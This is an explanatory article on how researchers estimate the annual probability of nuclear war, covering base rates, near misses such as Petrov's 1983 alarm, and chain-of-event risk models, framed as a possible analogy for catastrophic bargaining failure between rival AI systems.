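# Annual nuclear war probability estimates as a model for catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems

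## What is estimated, and why it is compared with conflict between AI systems

An annual nuclear war probability is the chance that a nuclear war starts within a given year. Researchers cannot estimate it from the historical record in the usual way, because nuclear weapons have been used in war only against Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in August 1945. They instead count the incidents that could have led to war, model the steps by which one might start, survey experts and run forecasting tournaments. Their estimates range from a few hundredths of a per cent a year to more than 2%, and much of that spread exists because they are not all estimating the same event.

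Some people who study advanced AI are interested in nuclear crises because they worry that rival companies or states may each build a powerful AI system, and that these systems may make demands of one another and back them with threats. The Cold War is the obvious precedent. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges (2021) uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to argue that this danger would remain even if the systems were aligned, meaning that they try to do what their developers want, or actually do it. The American and Soviet governments both had values human enough to regard total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and each would probably have preferred complete surrender to such a war, yet they came close to fighting one.

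Torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy facing a superintelligent Khrushchev would have had no guarantee of safety, because two brilliant negotiators can still hold incompatible views about which deals are acceptable or which threats are real. This claim is fairly modest, since superintelligent leaders could still have been a hundred times safer than the real ones. Torges does not attach a probability to the claim.

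*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses in more detail how AI could reduce conflict. AI systems could consider more possible settlements than people can, monitor agreements, or act as mediators. But the selfish motives behind a conflict also give each party a reason to use AI to gain an advantage over the other, and conflicts between AI systems acting on the parties' behalf could develop faster and on a larger scale. The paper compares AI systems to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves.

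### Bargaining failure

A bargaining failure is an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement they could have reached. Torges uses the term only for cases where each party ends up *much* worse off. The idea comes from the study of war between states. Fearon (1995) explains it with a small example in *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

Two states can agree on how to split $100 or go to war over it. War costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100, so it is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Together they expect only $60 from war, because fighting costs them $40 in total. War is therefore a bargaining failure, since both states would do better with any split that gives each more than $30, which in whole dollars means any split from 31/69 to 69/31.

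The test applies to what each side can expect before the war. In this example the winner gets $80, which is more than any of those deals would have paid, and may well feel that the war was worth it. A large nuclear war would leave no side better off than a deal would have.

In general, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be the chance that state A wins, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs of war to each side as shares of the prize. War is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Both prefer a deal that gives A the share *x* whenever

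*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The width of this range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the total cost of the war. Fearon needs three assumptions for the result: there is one true probability of victory, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and the prize is divisible. He regards all three as undemanding. Even when the prize looks indivisible, such as a throne, the two sides can usually make side payments or trade on other issues.

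Now suppose that war costs each side $120 instead of $20. Its expected value falls to −$70, so a state would do better to hand over the entire $100 than to fight. Every possible split now beats war for both sides, which explains Torges's remark about surrender. This wider range gives the parties more ways to avoid war but also more to quarrel over, so the most destructive wars are not necessarily the easiest to avoid. Each side can hold out for nearly everything, reasoning that the other would sooner give in than fight, and if both do this they may fight over a prize that neither thinks is worth a war. Fearon asks what prevents states from settling somewhere in the range, and most of the theory of crisis bargaining is an attempt to answer that question.

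The size of the costs also matters to AI researchers. A later research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on conflict between AI systems, concerns "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that make everyone better off, whatever strategies they started with. One such change would make a failed negotiation less destructive without shifting bargaining power. In Fearon's example, cutting each side's cost of war from $20 to $5 would raise its value of fighting from $30 to $45. The agenda does not assume that such changes would be adopted, because an AI system, or the people supervising it, might already have locked in a commitment that rules them out.

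### Annual probability

Let *p* now stand for an annual probability, the chance that a stated event happens within one year. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same and each year is a fresh draw, the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>, and so the chance that the event happens at least once in *T* years is

P(*T* years) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

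The formula can be applied to a recent estimate by David Gross, a theoretical physicist who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize. He spent much of 2026 warning that the chance of nuclear war is now about 2% a year. In *'The chances of you living 50 years are very small'*, an April interview by Ghose, Gross said he started from older estimates of 1% a year and doubled them because the arms control treaties are gone and relations between nuclear powers have worsened. He called the result crude and not rigorous. He didn't use a model, so the figure is best taken as one well-informed person's judgement.

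| Annual probability | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Half-life | Mean waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 693 years | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 69 years | 100 years |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 86.7% | 34 years | 50 years |

The last two columns give the half-life and the mean waiting time. The half-life is the time by which the event has an even chance of having happened. It is the value of *T* at which (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup> equals one half, which at 2% is ln 0.5 / ln 0.98, or about 34 years. The mean waiting time is the average time until the event across all possible futures, and it equals 1/*p*, or 50 years at 2%. It is longer than the half-life because in a few of those futures the event doesn't happen for centuries, which raises the average.

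Press coverage of Gross's warning confused the half-life with the mean time until war. In Ghose's interview, Gross gives the "expected lifetime" at 2% as about 35 years, and an editorial note explains this as an average time until war. Gross himself used the phrase "mean lifetime" in Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’*, giving 35 years for a 2% annual risk and 67 for 1%. Those are roughly the half-lives; the means are 50 and 100 years. Anyone who took 35 years as the mean would infer an annual risk of nearly 3%. NDTV then reported that humanity could face catastrophe within roughly 35 years, which sounds like a deadline, although under a constant 2% risk the thirty-fifth year is no more dangerous than the first. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026), a press release from July, correctly gives a half-life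 of 34 years. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses the mean correctly, matching a 0.1% annual risk to a wait of about 1,000 years.

The assumption of a constant *p* is questionable. Gross thinks the risk has doubled since the end of the twentieth century, so it would be odd to hold it fixed for the next 35 years. If the risk changes, the cumulative probability is 1 minus the product of each year's chance of avoiding nuclear war. An annual figure also averages quiet months with dangerous weeks, and the dangerous weeks are more relevant to a comparison with standoffs.

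### Which event

Gross converts a 2% annual chance of nuclear war into a half-life "of civilization", which is valid only if any nuclear war would end civilization. He told Scientific American that dying in such a war is a pretty safe assumption, but in the same interview he imagined a small one that kills a few hundred million people. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) insists on considering the whole spectrum of nuclear wars, from one detonation in a remote area to a large-scale exchange, and sees no credible scenario in which humanity dies out.

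How much the choice of event matters is easiest to see when one group of people answers several versions of the question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments. Their median forecast for 2030 was 4% for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people in a single event. For nuclear weapons killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years it was 0.5%, and for human extinction 0.001%. From top to bottom that is a factor of 4,000, with the same date and the same kind of forecaster. (Only 37 of them answered the first question, against 88 for the other two, so the exact ratio should not carry much weight.)

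Comparing two surveys of nuclear risk can be badly misleading if they cover different events. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) converts earlier expert forecasts into annual rates. The rate is 2.2% for a 2005 survey and 0.11% for the domain experts in the 2022 tournament, whose forecast covered the period to 2030. This twentyfold difference doesn't by itself show that the danger fell or that one group was far more alarmed, because the 2005 question covered any attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world, so one terrorist bomb would count, while the later question required some 800 million deaths. Williams and colleagues chose a threshold between the two for their own survey, defining a nuclear catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people.

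We can still infer something across thresholds because the events are nested. Every war that kills a tenth of humanity also kills at least 10 million people, so a person's estimate for the larger disaster sets a minimum, but no maximum, for their estimate for the smaller one. The threshold also matters for catastrophes other than nuclear war. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500, of any cause, that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Raising the threshold to 10% of the population lowers the rate to 0.2%.

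Conflict between AI systems needs to be defined with the same care, but so far it rarely has been. A yearly rate for "AI bargaining failure" has no meaning until someone specifies how much harm counts. In the broad sense, the term covers both two purchasing agents that fail to close a sale both would have liked and two systems whose dispute ends in a war that kills millions. Torges's examples range from lost gains from trade to human extinction.

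### Three uses of the comparison

Writers can ask three things of the nuclear comparison, and they call for different evidence.

The least demanding argument is a proof of possibility: capable parties who all dread a war can still run a serious risk of one. Torges uses the Cuban missile crisis to show this, and a single good case is enough. The argument depends on historical facts about what the leaders wanted and whether the danger was real. It needs no probability estimate beyond the judgement that the risk was well above zero. Because the crisis ended in a settlement, it demonstrates a risk of bargaining failure rather than an actual failure. Conventional wars are examples of actual failure, and Fearon set out to explain why they persist despite the losses they cause. No case with human leaders can show by itself that superintelligent AI systems would fail to reach a settlement, so Torges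 relies on a theoretical argument for that step.

A second use treats nuclear crises as a model of *how* bargaining breaks down. A dramatic example does little to support this use, which requires reason to think that the same causes operate in both settings and that conditions are similar enough for those causes to have similar effects. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the superpowers avoided nuclear war during the Cold War partly because they could communicate directly, had hours in which to decide, and recognized each other's nuclear red lines. The nuclear model would understate the risk of bargaining failure between two AI systems that had only seconds to decide and no shared red lines, but it might greatly overstate the risk if they could inspect each other's intentions in a way that Kennedy and Khrushchev could not. Theory and experiments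 on AI models can help establish how well the nuclear model fits, but the annual nuclear estimates provide little evidence about this.

The nuclear estimates need to be accurate only if they are used as a base rate, meaning a first guess at how often powerful AI systems would end up in catastrophic conflict. This use requires the strongest evidence, and forecasters do not even agree on the nuclear rate. Participants in the 2022 tournament could not settle whether the historical base rate was zero, one or two events in 77 years, and one team noted that the choice can change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Kempkey and colleagues warn against being reassured by the count of zero, because they think it reflects a continuously high risk that the superpowers managed, sometimes barely.

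Even an agreed figure would be hard to apply to AI systems. An annual rate combines how often crises arise with how often they end in war, and there is no reason to expect AI systems to get into standoffs as often as states did during the Cold War. Many nuclear estimates also include launches after a false alarm and terrorist attacks, which may involve no bargaining. A base rate for failed bargaining would have to exclude these cases, and they cannot be separated out of a single figure such as Gross's 2%.

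## Eighty-one years without nuclear war and the record of near misses

No state has attacked another with a nuclear weapon since August 1945. It makes sense to calculate a base rate from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, because until then nobody could have answered an American nuclear attack in kind. Dividing zero nuclear wars by the 77 years since then gives an annual probability of zero, which hardly anyone believes, so the estimate has to come from a method that allows for wars that could have happened but didn't.

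### Estimating from zero events

The best-known method is Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, an event that has happened *S* times in *T* trials has a (*S* + 1)/(*T* + 2) chance of happening in the next trial. With no nuclear wars in 77 years, that is 1/79, or about 1.3% a year. The rule in effect adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a nuclear war and one without. These represent the assumption, made before seeing any evidence, that every annual probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

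A Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and near 100%. It is equivalent to adding half a year of war and half a year of peace to the record, which makes the estimate 0.5/78, or about 0.64%. The historical evidence is the same in both calculations, and the estimate halves because this prior adds half a year of war instead of a full year.

A 95% upper bound is the highest annual probability at which a run of 77 years without nuclear war would still have had a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>77</sup> = 0.05 gives 3.8%, and a common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of years, gives 3.9%. This bound is not a best guess, and it has no matching lower bound because lower probabilities fit a record with no nuclear wars better.

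| If the annual probability had been | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 3.8% | 5% |

Gross's 2% is therefore compatible with the record. Eighty-one years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely at an annual risk of 0.1% as at 1%, so the record is weak evidence for choosing between them. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, concludes that we can't tell from either the data or the arguments whether nuclear war comes once in 100 years or once in 10,000.

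The estimate depends mostly on what a person believed at the start. Suppose someone's belief in 1949 was equivalent to having seen one nuclear war in 20 years, or a 5% chance per year. After 77 years without nuclear war, their estimate should fall to 1/97, or about 1%. Someone who started with the equivalent of one war in 1,000 years should now estimate 1/1,077, only slightly lower than before.

Laplace's rule, applied to the years since 1949, gives the same 1.3% annual probability for every kind of nuclear war, because none has happened. That includes a single warhead used on a remote base, a war that kills 10 million people and a war that kills everybody. The true probabilities must differ, but we can't tell by how much from a count of zero.

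Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* explains how to apply the rule over several trials. Each further year of peace counts as new evidence, so the estimated risk falls as the years pass. Starting from 1.3%, the chance of 50 more peaceful years is 78/128, which leaves a 39% chance of war by 2076. The 1.3% should not be treated as a constant annual risk, which would give 47%. The choice of time unit also affects the answer, but only slightly here. Treating the record as roughly eight peaceful decades gives a 10% chance of war in the next decade, compared with 11% when the trials are years.

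The chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war is more useful than an annual probability for a comparison with standoffs, but the evidence for it is even thinner. Steward counts only three crises in which nuclear war was a credible prospect: the Cuban missile crisis, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999. If each had carried a 10% risk, the chance of getting through all three would still have been 73%. With no nuclear war in three crises, the 95% upper bound on the per-crisis probability is 63%, which rules out very little.

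### Whether the long peace is unusual

The nuclear record is so short that a longer record of ordinary wars might help. Many scholars call the decades after 1945 the "long peace" and think large wars became rarer, perhaps because of nuclear weapons. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether they had, using the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle.

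The test compares history with a stationary model, in which the process that generates wars never changes. In the model, new wars start at a constant average rate, about one every 1.9 years, and their sizes follow a power law, so most are fairly small and a very few are enormous. Clauset calls a war large if it is in the top quarter by size, which means at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

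A peace like the one after 1945 is unsurprising even if nothing about the causes of war had changed. Clauset tested this by simulating many alternative histories, keeping the real starting dates of the wars and drawing each war's size at random from the real list. In 62% of these histories, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars. A run as violent as 1914–1939 appeared in 11%. The postwar pattern would have to last for about a century after 2003 to pass the usual statistical test. With no large wars at all, it would pass only a few decades sooner.

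Clauset did not detect a change, but with so few large wars the test could pick up only a dramatic shift, so the result doesn't show that there was no change. Clauset also accepts that there is substantial evidence of other kinds for a real trend towards peace. Because the data cover the whole world, more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia could cancel out a real peace among mostly European powers. This is a serious limitation for the nuclear question, since nuclear deterrence is supposed to explain peace among the major powers specifically.

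The stationary model gives a base rate of 0.6% a year for a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or about one every 161 years. But the model does not account for nuclear weapons, which might make such a war much less likely and would make it deadlier.

Even if a decline in large wars were proven, its cause would still be uncertain, because it is harder to explain why a war didn't happen than why one did. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* points out that historians still disagree about what caused the First World War, despite having millions of pages of documents.

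### Sixty incidents

Incidents that might have led to nuclear war are far more common than nuclear wars, so researchers collect them. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60, perhaps the largest such collection at the time. The list draws largely on earlier surveys of crises, accidents and false alarms, and includes the one actual nuclear war, in 1945.

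They sort the incidents by how a nuclear war could have started, using 14 scenarios in two main branches. In one branch, a state knows it is not under nuclear attack but feels threatened enough to strike first. This branch has six scenarios because escalation can start from a war that a nuclear-armed state fights directly, a proxy war or a crisis short of war, and in each case it can be deliberate or inadvertent.

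In the other branch, a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack and launches what it takes to be retaliation. Four of the eight scenarios in this branch begin with a real nuclear explosion that no government ordered, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb. The other four begin with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a rocket launch, a human error or an equipment fault.

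| How the danger arose | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Deliberate escalation in a war or crisis | 29 |
| Inadvertent escalation in a war or crisis | 5 |
| False alarm | 15 |
| Accident, terrorism or loss of control over weapons | 11 |

Wars and crises account for 34 of the 60 incidents. These might resemble a standoff between AI systems, though several are a poor match. In 1982 Britain sent ships carrying nuclear depth charges to fight Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons. In 1990 the American defense secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered a study of using nuclear weapons against the Iraqi army, and later said he had merely been curious. The other categories also include marginal cases, such as the Islamic State's attempt to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Treating all 60 incidents as near misses of equal weight would be a mistake.

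Baum and colleagues expect that their list includes a larger share of American incidents than of other countries', because the United States is relatively open about its nuclear history. Of the 15 false alarms, ten were American, four Soviet or Russian and one French. Yet a former head of Soviet nuclear command and control spoke of frequent false alarms, which he blamed on unreliable warning technology. The true number of false alarms is probably much higher than 15.

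Disputes between states account for 34 of the 60 incidents, or 57%, but that figure does not measure their share of the risk. Baum and colleagues did not rate how close each incident came to war, because experts disagree about that. The categories also affect one another. Officers are more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, so a dispute can make an equipment fault dangerous even when neither government intends to fight.

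### The training tape and the five missiles

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a major Soviet nuclear attack under way. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating an attack into a computer running the live warning system. Missile crews went on high alert and nuclear bombers prepared to take off. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, one step below the conference that brings in the president. Early-warning radars and satellites showed no sign of an attack, and the officers ended the conference after six minutes.

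Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to ask what kind of mechanism made such incidents possible. A State Department official wrote in a memo that such false alerts were not rare, and found the complacency about them disturbing. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) write in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report from the London institute Chatham House, that NORAD changed its standards of evidence in 1980.

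But a faulty computer chip caused another false warning of an attack that June. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone at 2:26 a.m. that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, he was told there were 2,200. About a minute before he was due to alert the president, he learned in a third call that no other warning system had detected any missiles.

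In September 1983, one Soviet officer had to rely on his own judgment to doubt a warning of attack, whereas radars and satellites had provided grounds for doubt in 1979. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering a supervisor's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system indicated that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles. US-Soviet relations were already very bad, and earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

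Protocol required Petrov to report the warning to his superiors immediately, because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. But five missiles seemed far too few for an American first strike, and the system could not detect the missiles' trails. Petrov decided the alarm was false, then had to wait another 15 to 20 minutes to learn whether he was right. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds.

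Accounts differ on what Petrov did with this judgement. Baum and colleagues write that he chose not to report the matter to his superiors, while Lewis and colleagues write that he reported it to them as a false alarm. The difference affects how close the incident came to war, because others could have overruled him if he reported the warning, whereas the outcome depended almost entirely on him if he did not.

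### How near the misses were

The political scientist Scott Sagan made much of the case for fragility in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and errors in the American nuclear forces. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019) retells one of his cases. In August 1962, the crew of an American B-52 carrying thermonuclear bombs made a navigational error over Alaska and flew about 1,300 miles on the wrong course without noticing. The bomber was within 300 miles of Soviet airspace, and within range of Soviet interceptors, when a radar station in Alaska detected the error and radioed a correction.

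Lewis and colleagues describe 13 near misses between 1962 and 2002 and conclude that the world has been lucky. They argue that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions by disobeying protocol, and that the absence of nuclear war therefore does not prove that deterrence worked. They think the risk of inadvertent use is higher than most people had assumed.

In *“On the brink”—really?*, Tertrais (2017) examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons behaved prudently, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

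The two sides disagree less about the events than about how to describe the people who stopped them. Petrov's doubt was luck if most officers in his position would have reported the warning as real, but it was a safeguard, though one no rulebook provided for, if most would have doubted it too. Lewis and colleagues, who treat the incident as a warning, concede that someone further up the chain of command might have reached the same conclusion. Baum (2018), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, treats it as evidence of restraint and uses it against an early mathematical model which assumed that a state would always launch if it could not resolve an alarm in time. Petrov did not wait for proof that the alarm was false.

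The number of near misses adds almost no information about the annual probability of nuclear war beyond what 77 years of peace already provide. Suppose there were *n* near misses in those years and none led to war. Their frequency is *n*/77 a year, and under Laplace's rule, the chance that the next one leads to war is 1/(*n* + 2). Multiplying the two gives an annual probability of 1.1% for the 13 cases in the Chatham House report and 1.2% for Tertrais's 49. Discovering another near miss in an archive raises the estimated frequency of near misses, but it lowers the estimated chance that one leads to war by almost the same proportion.

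Details about how each incident ended can change the estimate. A near miss is reassuring if whatever stopped it would probably stop the next one. In 1979 and 1980, independent sensors contradicted a faulty display, as they were meant to. That is decent evidence of a working safeguard, although the repeated alarms also show that the source of the trouble persisted.

In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. On one of them, five of the six safety devices failed, and only the sixth prevented a nuclear explosion. A designer who had counted on all six would have badly overestimated the bomb's safety. Arms Control Wonk (2019) observes that deterrence and diplomacy cannot explain why accidents like this caused no nuclear explosion. A peaceful record may owe something to deterrence, engineering and chance, which may not be equally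 reliable in future.

Tertrais gives deterrence much of the credit. In an older article, Tertrais argued that no nuclear-armed country had ever been invaded, and that India and Pakistan had launched no significant air or land operations against each other since the late 1980s, when both acquired a minimum nuclear capability. The Kargil War seems to contradict the second claim, because Pakistani troops entered Indian-held Kashmir and India bombed Pakistani positions. Whether the first claim is true depends on what counts as an invasion. Steward notes that Egypt, Syria, Iraq and Argentina have all attacked nuclear-armed countries or their territories.

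Benoît Pelopidas, who also worked on the Chatham House report, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that overconfidence in the ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and examines how people have failed to learn from past crises. If officials treat every lucky escape as proof of good management, they have no reason to fix what went wrong.

Tertrais seems right that writers use "near miss" too loosely, and many of the 60 incidents were a long way from nuclear war. But prudent behaviour in most cases is not very reassuring when one failure could start a nuclear war. Toton and Scouras say nobody has assessed how likely Sagan's cases were to lead to nuclear escalation. Until someone does so convincingly, the near misses are much better evidence that the risk is real than for any estimate of its size.

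### Survivorship bias

If a nuclear war had killed all of humanity in 1983, nobody would now be counting the years without one. Anyone alive to examine the record would find no such war in it, however high the risk had been, so the record is less reassuring than it looks. Baum and colleagues give this as one reason to think that the true risk is higher than an estimate based on historical frequency.

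The size of this bias depends on how much a war would have reduced today's population. Suppose that the annual risk was 2%, so that 21 out of 100 possible histories stayed peaceful for 77 years, and that each war would have left half as many people alive today. The 79 histories with a war then contain as many people as 39.5 peaceful ones. Someone picked at random from all these histories would have a 21/(21 + 39.5), or 35%, chance of looking back on 77 years of peace. The bias raises the chance of a peaceful record from 21% to 35%, but the record is still evidence against a risk as high as 2%. If a war would have left nobody alive today, the chance would be 100% and the record would provide no evidence about the risk.

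For most nuclear wars the correction is therefore small. A war that killed 10 million people would leave well over 99% of humanity alive to record it. There is also a philosophical objection to making the correction at all. Safe histories contain more people than dangerous ones, so one's own existence may be some evidence of living in a safe one. Those who accept this argument can restore the information that the bias seemed to remove.

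The bias also affects the near misses. If a civilization-ending war has not happened, then something stopped every incident that could have caused one, whether the safeguards were excellent or poor. The good outcomes of these incidents are therefore no evidence that the safeguards are reliable, and only the details of what stopped them can help in judging that. The frequency of alarms and crises is much less distorted because survivors can count them, so researchers who build numerical models from near misses start with it.

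## Estimates built from chains of events

Engineers often estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened by splitting it into smaller failures, some of which have happened, and estimating each one. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, illustrates this in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* with the Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. In that crash, a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the plane down. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde tyres had failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of tyres on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. An analyst could have estimated the other steps from fires on other aircraft.

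For nuclear war, the chain usually starts with a crisis or a false alarm. A simple version is

annual probability ≈ crises per year × P(nuclear use | crisis) × P(full-scale war | nuclear use),

where the vertical bar means "given". Each probability applies only to cases in which the earlier steps have already happened.

### Hellman's Cuban model

In 2008 Hellman published what seems to have been the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He explains it for non-engineers in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a Stanford University course handout. Because he was working alone, he limited the analysis to one route to war, a crisis over Cuba.

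Hellman found three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have set off such a crisis. The first, the placement of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, did set one off. In the 1980s, President Reagan threatened to reimpose a naval blockade on Cuba, which would have broken one of the promises that ended the 1962 crisis. In the 2000s, American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe led Russia to hint at basing bombers in Cuba.

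| Step | Estimate | Basis | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event could start a Cuban crisis | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years | 6% a year |
| It becomes a major crisis | 1/3 | One of the three did | 2% a year |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Opinions of people involved in 1962, adjusted by Hellman | 0.2–1% a year |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Hellman's judgement | 0.02–0.5% a year |

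The first two steps rest on less data than they seem to. Multiplying 3/50 by 1/3 gives 1/50, so the number of initiating events cancels out. If Hellman had found six such events, the first figure would have doubled, the second would have halved, and the product would have stayed the same. The product therefore depends only on one crisis in 50 years. Hellman accepts that someone could argue for 1% or 4% a year instead of 2%, but that range is too narrow, because at the usual 95% confidence level, one event in 50 years is compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 11% a year.

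Hellman based the chance of nuclear use on what American officials said about the 1962 crisis. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because nobody in the White House knew that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and hardly anyone considered that Soviet troops on the island might have battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, as they in fact did.

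This is a good reason to think Bundy's figure was too low, but it doesn't show that the right figure is at least 10%. With Bundy's 1%, the bottom of the final range would fall from 0.02% to 0.002% a year. Kennedy's estimate is also hard to place in the chain, because he didn't specify what kind of war he meant. If he meant full-scale nuclear war, the last step reduces the estimate for no reason. Hellman included that step anyway to avoid seeming alarmist.

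Hellman called the result a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that doesn't involve Cuba. It is a lower bound only if the estimates within the chain are not too high. He has since become more pessimistic about them. Hellman (2022) put the chance that a crisis like the one in 1962 escalates to full-scale nuclear war at more than 10%. The equivalent figure in the 2008 model, found by multiplying the probabilities of the last two steps, ranges from 1% to 25%.

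### War by false alarm

Hellman's model does not separate deliberate escalation from mistakes. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled only mistaken launches, in which the United States or Russia fires missiles because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of events that could produce it. A mistaken launch requires a false alarm, officers who treat it as serious enough to bring to the leader, and a leader who decides to launch. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds the rates of separate routes when any one of them is enough.

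Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as a Poisson process, in which events arrive at random but at a constant average rate. If there are *x* alarms a year and each has a chance *q* of ending in a launch, then mistaken launches have a rate of *xq* a year, and the chance of at least one in *t* years is

1 − e<sup>−*xqt*</sup>.

For example, if there were two serious alarms a year and each had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a launch, the annual probability of a launch would be about 0.2%.

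The alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983. Officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year because one sensor system showed signs of a missile launch. A second kind of sensor seemed to confirm the signs twice a year in three of those years and never in the other four. As far as anyone knows, no American alarm has reached the next level, at which the president decides whether to launch. A Russian alarm reached that level in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine.

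An alarm is much more dangerous during a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm periods both countries want satellites and radar to agree before they consider launching, but that in a crisis one kind of sensor is enough. An alarm that officers cannot explain before time runs out may also count as evidence of an attack. They quote Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave intelligence about the enemy's intentions the same weight as satellites and radar, and that any two of the three were enough. In a crisis, the tension itself could count as one of the two, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to meet the requirement.

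They took the frequency of crises from Hellman, with 2% a year as the most likely value and 6% as the maximum, and assumed that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, they drew each one at random from a range of values and repeated the calculation 10,000 times.

| Assumption about calm periods | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader might launch after a false alarm | 2% a year | 0.9% | 0.02–7% |
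| A leader would never launch | 1% a year | 0.3% | 0.001–5% |

With these inputs, the two countries spend an average of about 14 hours a year in crisis, but those hours account for roughly half of the risk in the first row. An hour of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm.

Whether a leader would ever believe an alarm in calm times changes the typical result by a factor of about two to three. A weaker part of the model is the chance that a leader launches after a convincing alarm. No leader ever has, and Barrett and colleagues know of only one occasion, the Norwegian rocket, when a leader explicitly considered it. They estimate such probabilities in the same way as Laplace's rule, which gives a one in three chance of a launch at the next alarm after one alarm without a launch. That seems very high for something no leader has done, and they acknowledge that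 the shortcomings of their method may be most obvious here.

Under this method, halving the rate of false alarms reduces the estimated risk by less than half, because with fewer harmless alarms on record there is less evidence that officers would dismiss the next one.

Barrett and colleagues checked their result against 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war, but that record excludes only probabilities above about 8% a year. They also noted that their median for the first row is close to Hellman's estimate of 1% a year. The agreement is weak support because they borrowed his crisis rate and his 1% covers every cause of war.

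### Lundgren's three pathways

*What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) gives a higher estimate, a 61% chance of nuclear war over the 66 years from 1945. No such war happened, so this is a claim about how dangerous those years were. Lundgren assumes an initial probability for each of three pathways to nuclear war, then revises it to account for the years without one.

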